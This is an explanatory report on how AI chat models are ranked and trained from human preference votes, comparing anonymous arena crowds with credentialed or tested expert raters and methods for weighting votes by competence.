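# Expert raters instead of anonymous crowd votes for judging and training AI models

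## What crowd votes measure and why experts were proposed

Companies that build AI chat models need to know whether one model answers better than another. Exam-style tests work for questions with a known answer, but many requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis, have no answer key, so developers ask people to judge the answers. The best-known method is the public arena, a website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking, and developers use both the ranking and the votes to decide what to build.

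A weakness of anonymous crowd voting is that the person who asks a question also picks the winning answer, and people who ask about a drug or a contract usually do so because they do not know the answer. The main alternative gives more weight to expert raters, people whose credentials, record or tested skill in a field were checked before their judgments counted.

### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

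The largest arena opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a university project run under the name LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, without suggestions from the site, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then votes for that model, declares a tie or marks both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A keyword filter removes conversations that contain a model or company name, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count.

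Arena lists a new model on its leaderboard only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Since May 2026, some votes have also come from people who didn't ask to compare models, because Arena turns a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model comparisons. Voters in those comparisons favoured the answer on the left, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and Arena now corrects for this.

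Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because they reasoned that nobody could hold so many strangers to one grading standard. Later evidence supports this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million arena votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People's standards changed without altering their sense of which answer was better. However, a pairwise preference doesn't show whether the winner was any good.

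### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

To turn votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength score. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If models A and B have equal strengths, the probability that A beats B is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A becomes stronger relative to B. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. Only differences in strength affect these probabilities, so the analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

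Leaderboards print these strengths on the Elo scale, which chess players know. To convert, multiply the strength by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and add a constant to every model's score. With R for the converted score, the same formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B. The gap in strength is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, which equals 191 Elo points. With a gap of 400 points, A would win ten votes out of eleven. The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are far smaller. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. A seven-point lead gives Carbon a 51 percent chance of winning a given vote against Argon.

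The arena first ranked models with the Elo method from chess, which updates both ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to Bradley-Terry, under which the order of games has no effect. It explained that order should not matter because most models stay fixed, unlike chess players, who improve and decline, and because the arena has the full record of the models' games.

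The formula assigns a number to each model but doesn't account for who is voting, so a cardiologist's vote on a question about heart drugs changes the scores as much as a teenager's.

### From preferences to a training target

AI companies also use the same equation to train their models. A developer collects pairs of answers along with people's choices between them, and trains a separate network, the reward model, to score any answer. Training adjusts the network until the difference between two answers' scores predicts, through the Bradley-Terry formula, how often people prefer one to the other. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. No person reads most of the answers at this stage, because the reward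 model replaces the raters. Since it is trained on their choices, it cannot penalise a mistake that they consistently failed to notice.

Developers can use Arena votes directly in this process. Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. In an introduction to the site, LMArena said developers learn from voters which phrasing sounds more helpful and which tone feels more human.

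### What a visitor can and cannot judge

Suppose a man asks two AI models how his mother should take methotrexate, newly prescribed for her rheumatoid arthritis. Model A replies warmly, under neat headings, that she should take 15 mg once a day with food, and lists side effects to watch for. Model B replies in two plain sentences that she should take 15 mg once a week, always on the same day.

The visitor can tell that A is friendlier and better organised, and that it anticipated his next question. These are real merits, and he is competent to judge them. He may also notice that the two answers disagree about the schedule, but he can't tell from the screen which is right, and the confident, thorough answer looks like the safer choice. A pharmacist would notice the word "day", because people with arthritis take methotrexate weekly and taking it daily can kill them.

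Collecting more votes does not fix this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not an error that most voters share. If eight in ten visitors prefer A's answer, ten thousand votes will only measure that preference more precisely. The votes lack what this report calls correctness sensitivity, which is how strongly a rating responds to whether an answer is true or safe, as opposed to how it reads.

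Some visitors do look up the dose. But the arena's own team had graduate students fact-check a sample of battles, and *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the extra disagreement between the crowd and the checkers to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

### The case for crowd votes

Crowd votes are still the better tool for many purposes. Nobody has collected expert judgments on a comparable scale. The text leaderboard of November 2026 was based on 9.2 million votes across 427 models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted, and they wrote in more than 100 languages, though 77 percent of conversations were in English.

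The questions are also real ones that people bring themselves. When the team sorted them by topic, it found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1 percent of the questions. LMArena says about 70 percent of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard for a developer to memorise the test. Anyone can take part, and the company publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations.

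For a poem or a film recommendation, there may be no fact that an expert knows and the user does not. If the goal is to learn which answer people like, the direct way is to ask them. Chiang and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric on a conference poster. Some voters are experts anyway, and LMArena argues that its unpaid volunteers include some whom no labelling firm could hire, although anonymous votes don't show which voters they are.

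Arena has a commercial stake in this argument because it makes its money selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its founders were more cautious in 2024. They expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, warned that the prompts might not reflect specialised fields, and acknowledged that their study measured helpfulness but not safety.

### Llama 4: a model tuned for the vote

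Fresh prompts stop a developer from memorising the questions, but the developer can still learn what voters prefer, as Meta showed in April 2025.

On 5 April Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a second-place arena score of 1417, but this had been earned by "an experimental chat version" rather than the version Meta had released. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then entered the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

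Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Llama 4 that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He was speaking in a podcast interview excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison in *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

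A fall of thirty places is less dramatic than it sounds, because neighbouring models often differ by only a few points. We also can't tell from the votes whether the tuned version made more factual errors than the plain one. But the episode does show that a developer can rise far in the rankings by tuning a model to what voters like, and that Meta did not think the tuned version was the one to release.

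The arena already had a partial defence called style control. It adds terms for features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, estimates how much those features sway voters, and removes their effect from the scores. With style control on, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth. Most of its advantage remained, which may be because voters liked the substance of its answers or because they were charmed by aspects of style that measures such as a count of headings do not capture. A similar correction for accuracy would need a record of which answers were true, which votes do not provide.

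A developer who wants an Arena score for a model at its early release must now confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This rule addresses the problem of testing one version and releasing another, but developers can still tune the public model towards the vote, or test several private versions and release the one that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the Llama 4 release. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answered that every developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. Both accounts can be true, but giving developers equal access does not stop them from selecting models for the qualities that voters favour.

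### Three different proposals

People who want "more expertise" in these rankings may mean any of three things, and the methotrexate question shows how much the three differ. Suppose eight laypeople vote for the tidy, dangerous answer and two pharmacists vote for the correct one.

**Replacing the raters** means that only the pharmacists vote, while the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. The correct answer wins by two votes to none, but the sample is much smaller, and somebody has to find, vet and usually pay the two pharmacists.

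**Reweighting the raters**, or expert weighting, keeps all ten votes but counts some more than others. If each pharmacist's vote counts five times, the correct answer wins by ten to eight, but if it counts three times, the correct answer loses by eight to six. The result therefore depends on the size of the weights and on knowing which voters deserve them. That is hard to tell from Arena's public vote log, which, as Chen and colleagues describe it, identifies a voter only by a code derived from a network address. Arena's own weights correct for how often the site shows each pair of models, not for voters' competence.

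**Dividing the results by field**, or domain stratification, sorts the questions by subject but keeps the same voters. Arena has long done this for coding, mathematics and other categories. A single score can hide large differences between fields. In a small test with 30 prompts per topic and an automated grader in place of voters, *Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 beat Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in 97 percent of comparisons on programming games in Python, but in only 53 percent on film recommendations. Yet on a medical leaderboard built this way, the same ten people vote on the methotrexate question, and the dangerous answer still wins by eight to two.

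A developer can combine the proposals, for instance with a medical leaderboard on which only physicians vote. But readers cannot tell from a label alone which proposal is in use. Arena, for example, selects prompts for its Expert leaderboard by difficulty and does not select voters by credentials.

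## How expert raters are chosen, checked and matched to questions

A ranking based on physicians' votes requires finding out which voters are physicians. One arena looks voters up in a medical register, another platform reads job titles off résumés, and Arena doesn't check voters for its Expert leaderboard. Even a verified physician may not know the subject of the question. A dermatologist who asks about strokes may know little more about the answer than the man who asked about methotrexate knew about his.

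### Checking who the raters are

Researchers at Stanford and several other institutions opened MedArena, an arena for clinicians, in March 2025. It works much like the public arena, but voters must first give evidence that they are clinicians. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this in the United States. One is an account with Doximity, a networking service that has signed up more than 80 percent of US doctors and links each account to a licensed clinician. The other is a National Provider Identifier, a number that the US government gives to healthcare providers and that the site looks up automatically. The Doximity route is probably stronger, because anyone could copy a provider number from the government's open register, and Wu and colleagues mention no further check that the person typing the number is its owner.

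Clinicians outside the US must also provide identification, such as a national ID or an institutional email address, but nobody verifies it because countries have no common system of medical credentials. Wu and colleagues count all 357 voters as credentialed without saying how many joined this way. Doximity also has an interest in the project. It has a co-author on the paper and offers its own medical assistant, DoxGPT. MedArena does not rank DoxGPT because outside software cannot send it questions.

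SciArena applies the same format to questions about scientific literature. A search system picks 30 passages from papers, and both models use the same passages to write an answer with citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) began with 102 researchers in the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and had used AI tools for literature searches. A member of the team gave each researcher an hour of training.

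The public can now vote on SciArena too, under a much looser rule. A vote counts if the voter accepts the terms of use and passes an anomaly check, borrowed from Chatbot Arena, that looks for people whose choices differ statistically from earlier votes. Neither condition requires any knowledge of science, and in principle the anomaly check could exclude a specialist who kept disagreeing with the majority. Zhao and colleagues still describe their votes as coming from researchers, and they give the same total, 20,832, for the first phase and for the whole platform, so readers can't tell how many votes came from the vetted group.

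There is good evidence that the raters in that group judged carefully. The team took 400 of the group's votes, 100 from each field, and had a second expert with a closely related research background judge the same two answers. The two experts agreed in 82 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. When raters rejudged their own earlier examples at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94 percent of the time.

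Three of the authors checked the public votes with an easier test. They reviewed 150 votes and set 17 aside because they did not know the subject well enough. They called 98 of the other 133 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible and 12 wrong. This 9 percent error rate is not comparable to the 18 percent disagreement among the vetted experts, because reviewers who only have to decide whether somebody else's vote is reasonable will approve many votes that they would not have cast themselves.

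### Matching the rater to the question

On both sites, as on the public arena, the person who asks the question also judges the answers, which keeps the questions realistic. Only about a third of the questions on MedArena asked for the kind of medical knowledge that exams test. Another third were about treatments and guidelines, about a fifth described a clinical case, and others asked for help with tasks such as appealing to an insurer or explaining a prognosis to a family.

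But clinicians also ask about things they don't know. One MedArena user asked whether metformin, a diabetes drug, can help treat Alzheimer's disease, and another asked for the latest evidence on calorie restriction and ageing. A physician can spot an implausible answer to such questions more easily than a layperson, but may still have to look up a fact to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Other users clearly did know which answer was correct. One showed the models a microscope image and explained after voting that model A had correctly recognised a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, while model B had invented a balloon-shaped structure. That vote is much better evidence of accuracy than one from someone who was guessing, but both voters are licensed and their votes count equally.

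MedArena's voters come from 106 subspecialties, and they can ask questions outside their own. The site groups its specialty results by the topic of the question rather than the voter's specialty, using a language model to assign each question to one of six groups. The cardiology result therefore includes votes from anyone who asked about the heart. It is also based on few comparisons, of which the top model won 20 of 27.

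A platform can avoid this by sending each question to a rater chosen for it, as the SciArena team did when it tested agreement. Matching matters even when the raters are working researchers. When the authors assessed questions on their own platform, they could not judge 17 votes, about one in nine, because the questions were outside their competence. The drawback of assigning questions is that the rater never needed the answer, and so may be a worse judge of whether it was useful.

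### What clinicians preferred on MedArena

Between early March and 1 November 2025, the 357 clinicians recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models. Of those who stated their credentials, 84 percent were physicians, and 62 percent of all the clinicians had been licensed for at least five years. The median vote took 55 seconds, and the average was two and a half minutes.

In the paper's text, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking ranks first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main table omits two models with too few votes, apparently including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at 1128 points and GPT-4o at 1103. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 30 to 45 points, so the 25-point lead could easily be chance.

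The clinicians could add a reason for their choice, and did so for 153 votes. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth the use of references and current guidelines. Accuracy ranks second in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract puts clarity of presentation ahead of it. The mix depended on the task, with presentation accounting for 60 percent of the reasons on questions about communicating with patients and detail for 75 percent on paperwork.

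The stated reasons are limited evidence of what clinicians value. More than nine votes in ten came without a reason, and people who explain themselves may differ from people who don't. When both answers are accurate, even a clinician who cares most about accuracy has to choose on other grounds, such as thoroughness. The categories also overlap, because a language model sorted the reasons. It put a complaint that one model had cited a reference "which does not exist" under references, although this is a factual error. It put praise for instructions that covered patients with psoriasis under detail, although that detail might change the treatment.

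To find out whether formatting had swayed the clinicians, Wu and colleagues applied style control, as Arena does:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + ... + g₅z₅))).

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, as before. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each g is how strongly that feature sways voters. The five features were length, headings, lists, bold text and the presence of citations. Only bold text and lists had a statistically significant effect. The coefficient for bold text was 0.631, so if two models were equally strong, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win 65 percent of the time instead of 50. The coefficient for lists was −0.399, so an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only 40 percent of the time.

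Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others, but length had no significant effect after controlling for the other features.

Wu and colleagues conclude that style does not much affect the rankings, because the scores with and without the style correction have a correlation of 0.96. This is fair for the ranking as a whole but not for the top of it. They report that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third after the correction and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place. Their supplementary table, which leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, puts GPT-4o first instead, so the top model changed in both versions. Formatting such as bold type evidently can influence medically licensed raters too, and Wu and colleagues warn that voters may favour answers that are "incorrect but persuasive".

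More encouragingly, voters on SciArena seem to have noticed whether an answer's sources supported its claims. Zhao and colleagues used an automated grader to classify citations by whether the cited paper supported the claim. Supporting citations made an answer more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones made it less likely (−0.154). On Search Arena, a public arena for models that search the web, both kinds helped by almost the same amount (0.29 and 0.27). The SciArena voters' expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, since SciArena also removes formatting and gives both models the same papers.

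Both sites have lagged behind new models. MedArena had already collected more than 1,200 preferences by 23 April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), so it added fewer than 400 in the next six months. Its published results stop in November 2025. SciArena's ranking of 11 January 2026 covers more models, with 47 on the platform. OpenAI's o3 ranked first overall with 1151 points and also led in natural science and engineering, while Claude Opus 4.1 led in the humanities and social sciences and Gemini 3 Pro in healthcare. Newer models have since replaced all three at the top of the public arena.

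### Hired experts and private test sets

Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, hires experts as judges for its SEAL leaderboards and keeps the test questions private. An employer can ask for proof of a degree or licence, give each question to someone in the right field and dismiss careless raters, which a volunteer site can hardly do. OpenAI also recruited physicians for its HealthBench test, though mainly to write the marking criteria.

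Keeping the questions private helps keep them out of models' training data, where they could end up by accident or on purpose and let a model score well through memorization. It also makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test's particular features. This protection weakens with use, because many commercial models run only on their developers' servers. To test one of these models, Scale has to send it the questions and then rely on the developer not to study them.

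This protection also prevents outsiders from checking whether a set of legal questions resembles what lawyers do, whether the experts overlooked a second defensible answer, or whether a question on tax went to a tax lawyer. Readers have to take Scale's word, and the company has commercial reasons to want expert judgment to look valuable. If the same specialists write training data for Scale's customers and questions for its tests, the customers' models will have been trained on material similar to the tests, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

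A company can reduce the problem by publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the hidden ones was probably trained on them. The company could also let an outside auditor inspect the hidden questions and the raters' credentials under a confidentiality agreement.

Some of Scale's rankings don't need expert votes. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (July 2026) took its coding results from Scale's public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models try to fix real problems in software projects. GPT-5.4 led with 59.1 percent, in a statistical tie with Meta's Muse Spark at 55 percent. TechCentral called the leaderboard independent, but Scale sells data to model developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025.

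### Sorting the questions: Arena Expert

Arena selects questions rather than voters, which is much cheaper. In November 2025 it introduced an Expert leaderboard, which uses only votes on prompts that appear to be written by specialists. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* explains that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads each prompt without the answers and judges whether it shows expert reasoning or knowledge. About 5.5 percent of prompts pass, compared with about a third for an older category of hard prompts.

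A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts all the prompts into 23 occupational categories, which LMArena adapted from the US government's classification of jobs. A prompt can belong to several categories or none. Eight of the largest categories, including "Medicine and Healthcare" and "Legal and Government", have their own leaderboards.

None of this involves checking a voter's credentials, although Arena's later descriptions could give that impression. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, published a month after the launch, refers to prompts "from expert users", and a help page from Arena (2026) attributes them to "expert contributors". Neither describes any check of who these people are, and the tagging model cannot check because it receives only the prompt.

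A difficult prompt is weak evidence that its author can judge the answer. The sample prompts that LMArena published as expert include a request to explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and how it proves the existence of Nash equilibria, a central result in game theory. This request could come from a professor testing a model or from a student studying for an exam, who would be unable to spot a gap in the proof.

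Even so, the selection clearly affects the scores. The top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points on the Expert leaderboard, compared with an average of 66 points for hard prompts and 56 for all prompts in random samples with the same number of votes. LMArena takes this as a sign that expert prompts better distinguish strong models. That is probably right, but a wider range does not show that voters ranked the models correctly. The scores would also spread out if voters on technical questions strongly preferred answers that sounded technical.

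Two models from late 2025 show how large the effect can be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on all prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465, so Grok would win about 51 percent of votes between them. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, so Opus would win about 65 percent. Both sets of scores include the correction for style.

LMArena attributes the gap to experts' higher standards. Its data do not show this, because the two rankings differ in their questions and nobody knows how much their voters differ. Opus may have been better at hard problems, and ordinary voters may have been able to see that. The same analysis found that models that reason at length before answering tended to gain on expert prompts (median change of 15 points), while other models tended to lose (median change of minus 9). The difference in questions alone could explain this. Opus doesn't fit that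 explanation well, though, because the version that did not reason first gained more than the version that did.

The best support for Arena's approach comes from a comparison with GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals judge work from their own occupations. LMArena found that its Expert leaderboard ranked the models in much the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 led both lists, Grok 4 and GPT-4o came last in both, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in between. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only five models. LMArena accepts that its tags are noisier than hired experts' judgments would be. It also has money at stake, since its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

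The leader on Arena still depends on the type of question. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth overall in the last full week of November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. In Arena's creative writing ranking that month, Fable was first and Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, was fourth. A writer choosing a model would do well to look at the creative writing ranking, which is useful even without credentialed raters.

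### Sorting the voters: Scale Showdown

Scale's Showdown ranking sorts votes by the voter's profession. Scale gives its contributors free use of a chat application with models from many developers. From time to time the application shows two answers, and the user can pick one or skip the vote. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, took each user's most recent job title from a résumé and had a language model assign it to one of 12 professional groups. This is weaker than checking a medical register, because it relies on what people wrote about their jobs and may misclassify a surgeon who now runs a start-up.

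Gu and colleagues, who work for Scale, analysed 108,176 votes from May 2024 to November 2025. They asked whether knowing a voter's profession helps to predict the vote. To find out, they fitted one statistical model without profession and another with it, and compared the two with a likelihood ratio:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with profession − log-likelihood without it).

The log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the votes. Adding profession to the model added 209 coefficients (the test's degrees of freedom, or df), and extra coefficients always improve the fit a little, even if they are meaningless. If profession had no effect, the likelihood-ratio statistic (LR) would average about 209, but it was 392.62. Part of the excess was due to subject matter, because lawyers ask about law and engineers about software. When both models also included the prompt's topic, LR fell to 304.65.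 A value that high would still occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (df = 209, p < 0.001).

So profession is associated with preference even within a broad topic, but the average effect is small. An LR of 304.65 over all 108,176 votes improves the log-likelihood by about 0.0014 per vote, compared with a log loss of 0.69 per vote for a coin-toss guess. Knowing that a voter is a lawyer therefore barely helps predict any one vote. The test may also exaggerate the evidence. If a few lawyers voted hundreds of times and happened to dislike one model, their personal taste would look like a trait of the profession, and Gu and colleagues do not mention any correction for repeated votes by the same person.

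Particular models' scores can still depend a good deal on who votes. In 32,535 votes on coding tasks, software engineers gave all four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models clearly higher scores than people in other jobs did. Engineers may notice things in code that others miss, but they were also asking different questions. In the wider data, technology professionals wrote 30 percent of all technology prompts, but half of those about managing large server systems and only 19 percent of those about building AI models. Controlling for broad topic does not account for these differences.

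The gap is wider in medicine and law. When medical professionals asked about their own field, 61 percent of their questions were highly difficult, as were 51 percent of legal professionals' questions about law. Yet professionals wrote only 11 percent of the health questions and under 4 percent of the legal ones. If the public arena draws a roughly similar mix of people, laypeople cast most of the votes on its medical and legal leaderboards.

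In a March 2026 copy of Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash share first place, with about 8,500 votes each.

### Separating the rater from the question

An expert ranking can differ from an ordinary one because different people voted or because they voted on different questions. The table shows how each platform's votes are distributed.

| | Expert-level question | Ordinary question |
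|---|---|---|
| **Expert rater** | MedArena's harder questions; SciArena's first phase. These votes can show which model specialists prefer for their own work, but not whether laypeople would choose differently. | MedArena's basic questions; a lawyer asking for a recipe on Showdown. These can show what professionals like in an easy answer, but not what their training adds on a hard one. |
| **Lay rater** | An unknown share of Arena Expert. These can show which models become more popular on hard questions, but not whether voters recognised the correct answer. | Most of Arena's overall ranking. These can show which everyday answers people like, but not which model a specialist should use. |

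Measuring the effect of expertise requires comparing voters with different levels of expertise on the same questions, while measuring the effect of difficulty requires comparing the same voters on questions of different difficulty. None of the four platforms fully isolates either effect. Arena Expert changes the questions and probably some of the voters. Showdown compares different groups of voters, but each group asks its own questions.

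An overall vote share can hide disagreement between specialists and laypeople. Suppose that on hard questions specialists prefer model A to model B in 75 percent of votes, while laypeople are evenly split. If one voter in five is a specialist, A wins 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55 percent of the votes. The leaderboard would look the same if both groups preferred A 55 percent of the time. A hospital should pay close attention to what specialists think in the first case, but wouldn't need to consider their votes separately in the second.

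In principle, a researcher can take answers that the crowd has already compared, hide the result and ask specialists in the right field to compare the same answers. Any consistent difference comes from the raters, because the questions and answers are identical.

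## How votes can be weighted by competence

When specialists and laypeople vote on the same two answers, someone has to decide how much each vote counts. On the methotrexate question, two pharmacists outvote eight laypeople only if each pharmacist's vote counts more than four times as much as a layperson's. Probability theory can give the right weights if one answer is correct, the voters judge independently, and someone knows how often each voter is right.

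### The best weight for an independent voter

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem showing that majorities become more reliable as voters join, with accuracy approaching 100 percent, if the voters decide independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct answer. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 75 percent of the time with 11 voters and 98 percent of the time with 101. According to Feld and Grofman, the result also holds when voters differ in competence, as long as their average competence is better than chance.

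A simple majority wastes information if some voters are much better than others. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) describes a group in which two people are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than letting one of the best two decide alone. But if the best two decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time.

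The general rule is to give each voter the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and choose the answer with the larger total. Shapley and Grofman trace the proof to Shapley's work in 1979 and to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Before anyone votes, the two answers are equally likely to be correct, so the odds are 1 to 1. A vote for A from someone who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A vote for B from someone who is right 60 percent of the time divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The factors from independent votes multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The answer with the larger total weight is therefore more likely to be correct given all the votes, and no rule can do better than always choosing it.

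With natural logarithms, the 90 percent rater has a weight of 2.20 and the 60 percent rater has 0.41. The expert therefore outweighs five 60 percent raters, whose weights add up to 2.03, but not six, whose weights add up to 2.43. When all five disagree with the expert, the expert is right only 54 percent of the time.

If pharmacists are right 90 percent of the time and laypeople 60 percent, each pharmacist's vote counts as much as 5.4 laypeople's votes, and the correct methotrexate answer wins. If laypeople are instead right 64 percent of the time, the ratio drops below four and the dangerous answer wins. So a fairly small error in estimating competence can change the result.

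### When most voters share a mistake

Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If a common misconception leaves each voter with a 45 percent chance of choosing correctly, a majority vote among 11 people is right 37 percent of the time, among 101 people about 16 percent, and among 1,001 people less than 0.1 percent.

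A voter who is right 45 percent of the time has a log-odds weight of −0.20, so the best rule counts that person's vote for A as slight evidence for B. A leaderboard can't simply reverse such people's votes, though, because they may be right about most other things.

Suppose that 75 percent of voters choose correctly on three quarters of the questions, but only 15 percent do on the remaining quarter, where the wrong answer sounds better. The average voter is right 60 percent of the time. A huge crowd voting by majority will get nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 75 percent. By Condorcet's theorem, the crowd would almost never be wrong if its voters erred independently, but these voters tend to be wrong on the same questions.

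People who share mistakes provide less information than their number suggests. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, an article on combining judgments, gives a formula for how many independent judges J correlated ones are worth:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred judges are worth fewer than five independent ones. The formula is for combining numerical estimates, but votes have the same problem. Log-odds weights treat a hundred people who read the same misleading website as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs of people whose choices are correlated, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting the bloc as if it were one voter.

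### Testing raters on questions with known answers

Testing people is the most direct way to find out how often they are right. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the classical model, a method for questions such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Analysts ask experts to estimate both the quantities of interest and a set of calibration variables, often about ten. These are quantities from the same field whose true values the analysts know or will learn. The experts don't know these values, so they answer with ranges, such as one they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

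Each expert gets two scores. The statistical accuracy score measures whether the true values fell inside the expert's ranges as often as the expert implied. If seven out of ten true values fell outside the 90 percent ranges, the score is close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about nine times in a million. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The analysts multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

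*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80 percent of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) added 16 studies, and weighted panels won in 42 of the 49. Cooke has an obvious interest in this result, and in an earlier check by another researcher, Robert Clemen, weighted panels won in 9 of 14 studies, which was not a statistically significant advantage. But the later evidence is fairly strong, at least for numerical forecasts.

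The update also gives a reason not to rely on credentials alone. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. To see whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. By luck alone, a panel's real average accuracy would beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

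The weight each expert should get is much less certain than the overall benefit of weighting. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on the set.

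An AI developer could adapt the method by giving raters pairs of answers in which one contains a known error. But if a rater picks the correct answer in 18 of 20 pairs, the rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent, so the right weight could range from about 0.8 to 3.5. A rater with a perfect score would get an infinite weight unless the developer adjusted the formula.

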